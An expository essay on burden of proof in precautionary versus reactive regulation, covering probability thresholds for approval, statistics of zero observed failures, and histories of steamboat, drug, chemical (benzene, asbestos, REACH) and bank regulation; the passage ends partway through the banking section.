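# Burden of proof in precautionary and reactive regulation of new technologies

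## What a burden of proof is and what it decides

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. The term comes from the courtroom, but governments also assign a burden of proof whenever they regulate a new technology. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before anyone may sell it. In the United States, at least, the maker of a new kitchen gadget can usually start selling it without such proof, and anyone who thinks it is dangerous has to show that afterwards. Since 2023, the question of who should bear the burden has also come up for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Their developers have offered if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated capability.

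Suppose a company develops a sealant that plumbers spray inside old water pipes. A household saves $1,000 on new pipes if the sealant holds, but ends up $99,000 worse off if it breaks down and releases a poison into the drinking water. The company has treated 120 houses and watched them for a year, and no pipe has failed.

Suppose a company's sealant has been used in 120 houses without a failure. Under a rule that allows sales until someone shows that the sealant is dangerous, the company may sell it, because there are no failures to point to. Under a rule that bans sales until someone shows that the sealant fails in fewer than 1 house in 100, the company may not sell it on the same evidence, because 120 houses are too few to show that.

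### The parts of a burden

Writing a rule like either of these takes four separate decisions. The first is who carries the burden, here either the company or the agency that wants the sealant off the market. The second is whether that party must show that the sealant is safe, that it is dangerous, or that its benefits outweigh its risks. The third is the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The fourth is the default, meaning what happens to the sealant while nobody has met the burden.

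People who argue about "the burden of proof" often fail to distinguish who must prove something, what they must prove, and how strong the proof must be, although changing any one of these can be enough to put a sealant on the market or take it off. If the company bears the burden but only has to show that a failure rate under 1% is more likely than not, 120 houses without a failure will probably be enough. If it has to show instead that benefits outweigh risks, a sealant that saves each household $10,000 could pass with a failure rate that would keep one saving $1,000 off the market.

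The default, meaning the rule that applies until a decision is made, usually goes against whoever bears the burden of proof, so a company that has to prove safety also has to wait while it does so. But a legislature could leave the sealant on sale and give the company three years to prove it safe, or ban it at once and give the agency a year to prove it dangerous. Kaplow (2012) gives everyday examples of both defaults in *Burden of Proof*. People may not drive without first getting permission, but they may go about their lives unless a court commits them to an institution. He treats the default as immaterial in his model of licensing, which is right within the model because the tribunal already has its evidence and decides immediately. Real agencies can take years, and the default determines whether a product can be sold during that time.

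Lawyers also divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, applied for black lung benefits, and an administrative law judge at the U.S. Department of Labor found the evidence on each side equally good. Ondecko won because the department followed the "true doubt" rule, which favored the person claiming benefits in a tie. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The majority read a 1946 statute as putting the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order, in this case Ondecko, so the same evidence no longer entitled him to benefits.

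With a new technology, the duty to produce evidence often matters more than the tie-break, because at the start there is hardly any evidence to weigh. The party with the burden has to pay for the tests. Kaplow notes that when applying for permission is costly, only applicants with enough to gain will apply. A company that must test several hundred houses will drop a sealant that would earn less than the tests cost, however safe it might be. If the burden is on the agency instead, the agency has to buy the sealant, find willing households and monitor their water, and the sealant stays on sale if the agency's budget can't cover this alongside its other work.

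The usual reason courts put the burden of proof on the plaintiff is that, as an article from the State Bar of Michigan puts it, someone who files a lawsuit is disturbing the natural order of things and so should generally have to prove the facts. When the dispute is over regulating a new technology, both sides can use this argument. A company that changes what comes out of people's taps is disturbing the existing order, but so is an agency that interferes with a business that, so far as anyone knows, has hurt nobody.

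### Acting before harm and acting after it

A precautionary regime requires an activity to get permission or meet safety conditions before any harm has occurred. A reactive regime lets the activity go ahead until harm, or proof of danger, triggers a lawsuit, a ban or a new rule. Reactive regimes rely heavily on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens.

The threat of liability also works in advance, at least where the firm has the money to pay. Kaplow points out that this threat leaves the choice with the person acting, so it deters those with the least to gain from the act, whereas a licence refusal stops anyone whose evidence happens to fall short of the standard, including people who stood to gain a great deal. However, a refusal prevents the harm, while a lawsuit can only award damages for it.

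A regime can act before harm occurs and still be far from holding a product back until someone shows that it is safe. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) places the available tools on a range from precautionary bans to class action lawsuits, and argues that lawmakers have settled on a fairly light form of risk regulation in between. This form tends to assume that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it. It typically doesn't compensate people who get hurt, and it lacks the feedback that a stream of lawsuits provides.

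Most real systems mix the two approaches. A factory may need an environmental licence to open and then face inspections for as long as it runs. Revoking the licence both punishes past conduct and prevents more of it. The sealant company might need approval for its first thousand houses and answer only to the courts after that.

### Deriving the standard from the stakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* entry describes how theorists translate courts' standards of proof into probabilities: above 0.5 for an ordinary civil claim, perhaps 0.75 to 0.8 for "clear and convincing evidence", and something like 0.95 for guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Kaplow doubts that much reasoning supports the 50% line even in civil suits, and suspects it appeals to people because no other number stands out, apart from 0 and 100. He points out that nobody would choose surgery by a 50%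 rule. A doctor considers how likely the illness is, how much the operation would help a sick patient, and how much it would harm a healthy one.

The same weighing yields a standard for new products. Let B be the gain from a use that turns out safe, L the net loss from a use that turns out harmful, and p the probability of harm. Set the value of refusal at 0. Allowing the use is then worth, on average,

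(1 − p)B − pL

which is above zero only when p is below B/(B + L). For the sealant, B is $1,000 and L is $99,000, so L = 99B and the limit is 1,000/100,000, or 1%. That is where the "1 house in 100" in the stricter rule came from. If L merely equalled B, the limit would be 50%, the civil standard.

Medicine has long had its own version of the formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's result that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is how much treatment helps the sick and harm is how much it hurts the well. The formula for regulation is identical, with "refuse the product" in place of "treat" and "the product is harmful" in place of "the patient is sick". The formula also fits criminal law. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting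 a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 0.9 probability of guilt.

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so high stakes on their own do not justify a strict standard. The limit would still be 1% if both numbers were a thousand times larger. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials. Anyone who wants a stricter standard for a powerful technology has to argue that the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. The zero for refusal is only a reference point. If the old pipes leach lead and the sealant would stop it, that protection belongs in B, and the limit loosens.

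The formula also needs a value for p, and for a really new technology there may not be one. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* separates risk that regulators can quantify from "Knightian uncertainty", where they have no quantifiable knowledge of how likely an event is. Under Knightian uncertainty the formula gives no answer, and the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. The formula also doesn't include the option of waiting to learn more before deciding.

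### Why a clean record is not proof of safety

If none of 120 houses has a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is about 2.5%, well above the sealant's limit. This assumes that the houses are independent and that each has the same probability p of failing, so the chance of no failures in n houses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end is the largest p that would still give no failures 5% of the time, which is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n above about 30, it is very close to 3/n. It takes 300 houses without a failure to bring it down to 1%, and even then the company has excluded only failure rates higher than that.

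*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) presented this rule, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. The article covers published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient died or lost a limb from a blood vessel injury. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

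"No evidence of danger" is a very weak claim, because a company that had run no tests could make it truthfully. Evidence of safety requires a trial large enough that a dangerous product would probably have failed at least once. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) makes a similar complaint about biology, where researchers often read a statistically non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The usual significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it, so a researcher who wants evidence that an effect is absent needs a different method, such as an equivalence test.

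Whether a trial detects harm depends on more than its size. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and for how long. A sealant that crumbles in its eighth year will pass a one-year trial, however large. If all 120 houses stand on one estate with the same soft water, they are not really 120 independent trials.

Researchers disagree about how to use the 3/n figure. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, stress that it is a worst case and a poor guide to the most likely risk, for which they propose 2/(5n). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound in a further decision in order to be conservative may backfire, and that people would do better to be open about what they already know. Suppose an older sealant of the same type failed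 in 2 houses out of 50, and the agency thinks this record is just as relevant as the new trial. Pooling the two gives 2 failures in 170. The table shows how each estimate of p affects the decision.

| Failure rate used for p | Average value per house | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as observed | +$1,000 | Allow |
| 0.33%, from 2/(5n) | about +$670 | Allow |
| 1.2%, pooled with the older sealant | about −$180 | Refuse |
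| 2.5%, from 3/n | −$1,500 | Refuse |

Whoever chooses the row determines the outcome. The objection to the bottom row is that it counts caution twice, since L already includes the full harm. Drug safety work has a related problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the 3/n rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

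The case for the bottom row is about incentives, because the company chooses how many houses to test. If the agency went by 2/(5n), 40 clean houses would be enough to reach 1%, and a sealant that fails in 1 house out of 20 would get through 40 houses without a failure about 13% of the time. How much that matters depends on how many bad sealants companies submit, which is also a factor in Kaplow's account of the best threshold for licensing. The 13% is tolerable if most applicants have a sound product, but a serious problem if most don't.

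### False approval and false refusal

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a product that is harmful or, for medicines, ineffective, and a false refusal keeps out one that is safe and useful. For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard of proof reduces false approvals but increases false refusals.

How many wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections a regulator accepts should depend on the stakes. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) tries to calculate the best balance for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does nothing. The paper finds that allowing a 27.9% chance would minimise expected harm for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which it assumes no existing therapy. For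 prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it finds that even 2.5% is too lax.

The two errors also differ in who notices them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, describes a hypothetical boy who dies from a newly approved drug. He can be identified, and reporters interview his parents. If the same boy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never know that the drug existed. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, complained that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too many to count (quoted in Townhall, 2014). Companies seldom correct this imbalance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute observes in *The Danger of Too Much Caution* that they avoid complaining publicly about an agency with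 so much discretion over their products.

Henry Miller, a former FDA official quoted in the critics' essay, led the team that reviewed recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. These witnesses are all on one side, and an anecdote can establish that the incentive to delay exists but not how many patients it has harmed. The essay allows for one exception, AIDS patients, who organised and campaigned loudly and did put the agency under some pressure.

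The critics' further claim that false approvals correct themselves while false refusals don't holds only if someone can trace the harm to the product. Doctors often can when a drug makes people ill within days. But suppose the sealant's poison took fifteen years to damage the kidneys, and many of the families had moved by then. Their doctors would see scattered kidney cases in different cities and would have no particular reason to ask about the pipes.

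## Rules made after harm: steamboats, medicines and chemicals

When a steamboat's boiler exploded at a crowded landing, the cause was clear, and the whole town knew which boat it was and usually who owned it. Steamboats were therefore about as good a case as there could be for letting a technology operate and making its owners pay when it hurt people. The United States tried a strong version of this approach from 1838 to 1852, then turned to licences. American law on medicines and industrial chemicals later moved gradually in the same direction, with Congress usually acting only after a disaster.

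### Steamboats

In the 1820s a passenger scalded by a bursting boiler could sue, but had to prove that the owner or crew had been negligent. An explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, and another on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes what followed. The government first paid for research. A team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent five years on experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and by July Congress had passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives"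 of steamboat passengers.

Section 13 of the Act changed the burden of proof in lawsuits. If a boiler burst or steam escaped and injured someone, the accident itself was "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, enough to win the case unless the owner rebutted it. Instead of the passenger having to explain what had gone wrong, the owner, who had bought the boiler and hired the engineer, had to show that nobody had been careless.

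In *Steamboat New World v. King*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied section 13 and upheld a $2,500 award to Frederick King because the boat's owners had failed to prove there was no negligence. King, a former waiter on the *New World*, was riding free from Sacramento to San Francisco in June 1851 when a flue exploded and disabled him for life. Two inspectors had passed the boilers, and the owners maintained that the boat was carrying 23 pounds of steam, below the 35 allowed by the stricter certificate. But a rival boat was a quarter of a mile behind, and whichever reached Benicia first would pick up 25 to 50 passengers. One passenger saw the engineer run to a window ten or fifteen times to look back at the other boat.

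The section also determined who won when the evidence was evenly balanced. After an explosion killed a ship's cook named Murphy, an Ohio trial judge told the jury that Murphy's side could win only if the weight of the testimony favored it. In *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co*, the state's highest court held that this was an error, because the federal statute entitled Murphy's side to the verdict in a tie. Ondecko, the miner who lost his black lung benefits on evenly balanced evidence, would have kept them under a rule like this.

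The change took liability almost as far as it can go without making owners pay regardless of fault, but it had very little effect. Langlois and colleagues find that passengers brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Act also made it manslaughter to cause a death on board through negligence. Mashaw (2008) reports that prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and in six of those the government remitted some or all of the penalty.

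Mashaw takes these numbers from an 1848 report by Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents. Burke's informants complained that the severity of section 13 had driven worthy owners out of the business and left it "in hands less responsible". Some of the complaints may have been self-interested, but even a rule that few people invoked could be expected to have this effect if some owners had money to lose and others had none. The presumption could frighten only owners who were able to pay a judgment, and they were probably not the most reckless on the river.

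The 1838 Act had also required inspections, but they were close to useless. An owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector and then paid the inspector $5. The statute contained no test for a sound boiler. Because boats travelled long distances, captains could look for the most lenient inspector on the route, and inspectors competed for the fees. The owner had to show that the boat was safe, but in effect he also chose and paid the person who judged whether it was.

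A reference entry on the *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in seven explosions in the eight months before Congress acted again. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number presumably includes deaths on other waters or from other kinds of accident.

The new law barred customs officers from licensing a passenger steamer until they had "satisfactory evidence" that it met every requirement. A boat now stayed at the dock until it had been shown to be sound. Inspectors, now paid a government salary, tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, examined engineers and pilots, and swore an oath that the boat could run "without peril to life". If they refused a certificate, they had to give written reasons. The owner could appeal to a supervising inspector, but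 he could not try another board until he had fixed the fault. Proving a boat sound cost the owner only $20 to $35 a year, and the inspectors did most of the testing. The law left out freight boats, ferries and tugs, but Congress extended the licensing rule to all steam vessels in 1871.

Langlois and colleagues publish yearly rates for the western rivers, so the eight years before the change can be compared with the eight years after it.

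| Western rivers | 1845–1852 | 1853–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | 103 | 47 |
| Deaths from them | 1,191 | 578 |
| Person-miles travelled | 12.0 billion | 20.8 billion |
| Deaths per million person-miles | 0.099 | 0.028 |

Deaths fell by half while traffic grew by more than 70%. But steamboats had been getting safer for decades before anyone licensed them. Explosions per mile fell by about 92% between 1830, an unusually bad year, and 1852. Much of this came from better equipment, such as a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped. Older pumps stopped with the paddle wheels, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues project the earlier trend forward to 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853 and 0.0037 in 1860. The actual rate was 0.0022 in both years. So the law seems to have caused a large and immediate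 drop, which the old trend would have partly caught up with by 1860. Their statistics can't date the break precisely to 1852, because placing it in 1854 or 1856 also gives a significant, though weaker, result. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect in any version of their model.

Liability continued after licensing began, so the comparison isn't quite between the two. Langlois and colleagues write that the owners got Congress to drop the section 13 presumption in 1852. But the 1852 law repealed only earlier provisions inconsistent with it, and the Ohio court still treated section 13 as the law of the land when it decided Murphy's case. The new law also made a river captain liable for any resulting injury to passengers, however careful he had been, if he carried on after his pilot or engineer had called it unsafe.

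### Medicines

In 1937 a company could legally sell a poisonous medicine in the United States as long as the label was accurate. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the FDA act against false labelling and adulteration but did not require anyone to test a new drug. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee set out to make a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that had worked well against infections as a tablet and a powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments.

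Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people that autumn, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. For a reactive response, the recall went about as well as anyone could hope. The victims fell ill quickly and in the same way, doctors in Tulsa raised the alarm, and the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison. The FDA put almost all of its 239 field staff on the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, but less than six gallons had been enough to cause the deaths.

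The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir". Elixirs were supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If the firm had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground for the seizures. The firm's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." The FDA's commissioner pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, was still causing deaths and blindness years after it reached the market.

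A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. A medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, describes how the agency changed from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs into a regulator that oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

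The 1938 Act gave the company the burden of showing that a new drug was safe, but it did not require the FDA to approve the drug before it was sold. The company filed an application, and the FDA had at most 180 days to reject it for failing to show safety. If the agency did not act in time, even because a reviewer was overworked, the company could start selling. This combination is unusual because the company bore the burden of proof but also benefited if the FDA did nothing.

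Even so, the system kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the American applicant that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, the firm gave the drug to American doctors as an experiment, a practice the law barely regulated. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. A former medical director of a drug company testified there that with luck and good promotion a bag of asafetida, a foul-smelling plant resin, "can be made to look like a wonder drug". Public alarm over thalidomide carried through the bill that grew out of these hearings, although the bill had begun with a different aim.

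The 1962 amendments removed the time limit, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. They also required evidence that the drug did what its maker claimed, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in response to a safety disaster that the old law had largely averted.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

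In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure whether patients had gained from this. He started with the number of new chemical entities, which are drugs that contain a single compound nobody had sold before. American companies introduced about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of the drop was due to the law, he fitted a model to drug introductions from 1948 to 1962 and ran it forward. The model assumes that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, depending on how many prescriptions people have been buying and how much they spend on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have, about two-thirds of it by his estimate. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual figure was 16,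 a shortfall of about 200 drugs over eight years.

That is a loss only if the missing drugs were effective, so he also had to put a value on them. Suppose patients first buy 100 pills a year of a new drug at $2 each, and after some experience buy only 60. The last 40 pills were worth less to them than the price. If the value falls evenly from $2 for the sixtieth pill to $1 for the hundredth, patients lost ½ × 40 × $1 = $20 a year by believing the advertising. The law prevents losses like this, but it also deprives patients of the value of useful drugs that never appear. Peltzman compared drugs launched before and after 1962 to see how demand for them changed after launch. If exaggerated claims had been a big problem, sales of the older drugs should have faded as doctors learned the truth. He concluded that the benefits lost on effective drugs were far larger than the waste avoided, with a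 net effect like that of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, gives $300–400 million a year as the cost of the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The result was unwelcome in Washington. The journal later published a comment on the paper by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), and a 1977 essay from the Cato Institute described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy people gave such evaluations. There are good reasons to question the numbers, regardless of whose position they support.

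One weakness of Peltzman's model is that it rests on fifteen yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful even without a new law. Peltzman's best answer is a comparison with Britain, which had the same science and many more thalidomide victims. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This implies a fall of about 54% relative to Britain, compared with 66% in his model for the same years, and would put the number of missing drugs at around 150 rather than 200. He argues that the British comparison understates the damage, because British firms that also sold in America would drop a drug if the American rules made it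 unprofitable.

The valuation is weaker than the count because it treats doctors' and patients' purchases as the test of whether a drug works. Most patients with most illnesses get better anyway, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. After 1962 the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed some 3,400 products that had reached the market since 1938, and the agency eventually classed about 1,000 of them as ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing all along. Peltzman got the same result when he used expert ratings of drugs, which strengthens his case, but the paper leaves out drug safety, which he covered in a longer study. Preventing one disaster on the scale of thalidomide would count heavily in the regulation's favor.

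The paper also can't separate the effects of the law's parts, because the amendments changed the default, widened what companies had to prove, and tightened control of trials in the same year. Perhaps the effectiveness requirement caused most of the loss and a simple ban on sale without approval would have caused little, but his data are also consistent with the opposite.

### Chemicals: proof of safety for pesticides, proof of danger for the rest

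In American law, who bears the burden of proof for a chemical depends on its use. The maker of a product that kills insects or weeds must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and must supply the tests. The agency registers a pesticide only if it finds that normal use will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects", a standard that weighs benefits against risks. The burden stays with the maker after registration. If the EPA moves to cancel a registration, it must present a case against the product, but the company must still persuade the judge that the pesticide should stay on sale.

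In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covered nearly all other chemicals, from solvents to flame retardants. The law let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it and submit any safety data it had. If the agency didn't act in time, the company could begin production. The drug law of 1938 had a similar process, but the 1976 law did not require the company to show that its product was safe. The maker of the pipe sealant could have sent in a notice with no toxicity tests and started selling three months later if the EPA did not act.

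To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk". To make a company test a chemical, the agency generally had to find that it *might* present such a risk and that existing data were insufficient to tell. Because the tests themselves would have provided the evidence of risk, the EPA had difficulty requiring them for a chemical it knew nothing about. Instead of showing a possible risk, the agency could show that companies made the chemical in large quantities and that it reached many people. In 1988 a federal appeals court in Washington loosened the risk requirement, letting the EPA order tests on the basis of a more than theoretical suspicion, which could come from the behaviour of similar compounds. Each order still required a formal rule, which could take years to make and end up in court.

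Companies also had a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to report any substantial risk they discovered to the EPA. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 original chemicals. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. In almost thirty years the agency had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and Congress had written the ban on one of those groups, the PCBs once common in electrical equipment, into the Act itself.

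### Benzene and asbestos in court

Two court rulings raised the amount of proof that agencies needed. The first concerned benzene, which causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency assumed that a carcinogen has no safe level, so it chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It had good evidence of harm at high exposures but very little at 10 parts per million.

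The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the *Benzene* case. Justice Stevens wrote for four of the five justices in the majority. He read the law as requiring OSHA to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. He relied partly on the same 1946 statute under which Ondecko later lost his benefits. His examples left a wide gap between significant and insignificant risks. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

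Stevens added that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards caution when interpreting its data. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that workers would bear the risk of scientific uncertainty. OSHA then quantified the risk and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The evidence had therefore been obtainable, but the burden of proof left workers exposed to up to ten times that limit for nine more years.

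The asbestos ruling did more lasting damage to the losing agency. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban almost all products containing asbestos, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban.

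The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer. But the statute required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with an unreasonable risk, from a list that ran from warning labels to a complete ban, and the agency had compared a ban only with doing nothing. The court also found that the EPA had not looked hard enough at the dangers of substitutes, such as the possibility that cars with asbestos-free brakes would take longer to stop. Finally, the court objected to the cost of banning particular products, such as asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings, which it put at $30–40 million for each life saved.

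By the EPA's own totals, the whole ban would have cost roughly $2–5 million per life saved, so the case for it depended heavily on whether one assessed it as a whole or product by product. Assessing it product by product is reasonable, since an agency can ban brakes and leave shingles alone. The requirement to work through every milder option for every product is harder to defend, because the agency must do a large amount of analysis before it can restrict a substance that everyone agrees is deadly. The ruling left in place a ban on new uses and on a few products that had already mostly disappeared. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act for the next twenty-five years.

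### "No data, no market", and the American reform

The European Union put the duty to produce evidence on industry. Its chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), came into force in 2007, and its Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with a file of safety data, and larger tonnages require more data. Chemicals already on the market had to comply too, with deadlines from 2010 for the most widely used to 2018 for the rest. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

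The slogan overstates the change. A company that files a complete dossier can generally go ahead after three weeks, without formal approval, unless the European Chemicals Agency objects. The agency examines only a fraction of the dossiers in depth, and it often finds gaps in those. To restrict an ordinary chemical, European authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk. The full burden moves to industry only for substances on a special list, such as certain carcinogens, which companies may not use after a set date without authorisation. The applicant then has to show that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. So for most chemicals REACH changed who pays for the evidence but left the burden of persuasion with the authorities. The authorities still avoid the American circle, because they start with a file on the chemical.

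Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016 with large majorities from both parties. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, and if it lacks the information to judge, it must restrict the chemical until it has enough. This is close to what the 1962 amendments did for medicines, although chemical companies still don't have to submit a standard set of tests. For existing chemicals, the burden of proof stayed with the EPA, but Congress made it lighter. The agency can order tests without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous, it must ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and the "least burdensome" requirement is gone. It must also evaluate existing chemicals on a timetable, beginning with ten that included asbestos.

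The EPA issued a new asbestos ban in March 2024, thirty-five years after the first. It covers chrysotile, the only kind American companies still imported. The chlorine industry, which used chrysotile in filters at eight plants, had to stop importing it at once. The plants have at least five years to convert, and a company with several plants has up to twelve years to convert the last one. Most sheet gaskets containing asbestos were allowed until May 2026. The EU had required its members to ban chrysotile by 2005, with an exception for filters in existing chlorine plants.

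Industry groups challenged the American rule as too strict, and campaigners for asbestos victims challenged it as too weak. The cases went to the Fifth Circuit, which had thrown out the 1989 ban. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but three weeks later it dropped that plan and went back to defending the rule. The rule's timetable runs to 2036, and the rule does not cover the asbestos that builders put into walls, roofs and pipes decades ago.

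## Banking: permission to enter and triggers set in advance

Asbestos takes decades to kill, so an agency that must prove the danger has time to gather evidence, though people keep breathing the dust meanwhile. But a bank can go from apparently healthy to closed in two days. American law has required permission to open a national bank since 1863, more than forty years before Congress regulated the labels on medicines. Since 1991 it has also specified in advance what supervisors must do as a bank weakens.

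### Why a bank needs permission to open

Suppose 1,000 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank, which keeps $100,000 in cash and lends the rest to local businesses for five years. On a normal day a few customers want their money and the bank pays them. If 200 want it on the same day, the bank has to sell loans quickly at a low price, which can ruin it even if the loans are good. So anyone who hears a rumour about the bank has reason to withdraw early, even if they don't believe it. Customers of the bank across the street can't see its loans either, so they have a reason to withdraw too.

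Lawsuits do little to prevent this because a failed bank can't pay damages. Passengers had the same problem with steamboat owners.

Before the Civil War, the states chartered banks, and several had "free banking" laws that let anyone who deposited enough bonds with the state open one. Acts of 1863 and 1864 created national charters and a Comptroller of the Currency to grant them. Organisers had to raise at least $50,000 in a small town and $200,000 in a large city, and pay in half of it before opening. The law also made shareholders liable if a national bank failed, so they could lose their shares and then owe up to the face value of those shares again. But states kept chartering banks, often on easier terms, so organisers could shop around much as steamboat captains had shopped for inspectors.

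Neither the charter nor the extra liability was enough to protect depositors in the Depression. About 9,000 banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, and depositors lost around $1.3 billion. These banks had met the conditions for opening, but officials could not have known then what the banks' loans would be worth when farm prices collapsed. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country and let banks reopen only after officials had found them sound, so for about a week existing banks, like new ones, could not operate without approval.

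Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934 with a limit of $2,500 per depositor, which has since risen to $250,000. Nine insured banks failed that year, compared with about 4,000 suspensions the year before, although the weakest banks had already closed. Insured depositors have no reason to run on a bank or to care whether it is reckless. The bank's owners keep the winnings if a gamble pays off, while the insurer takes most of the loss if it doesn't. So the government now has to check how much risk banks take, because depositors can't do this and no longer need to.

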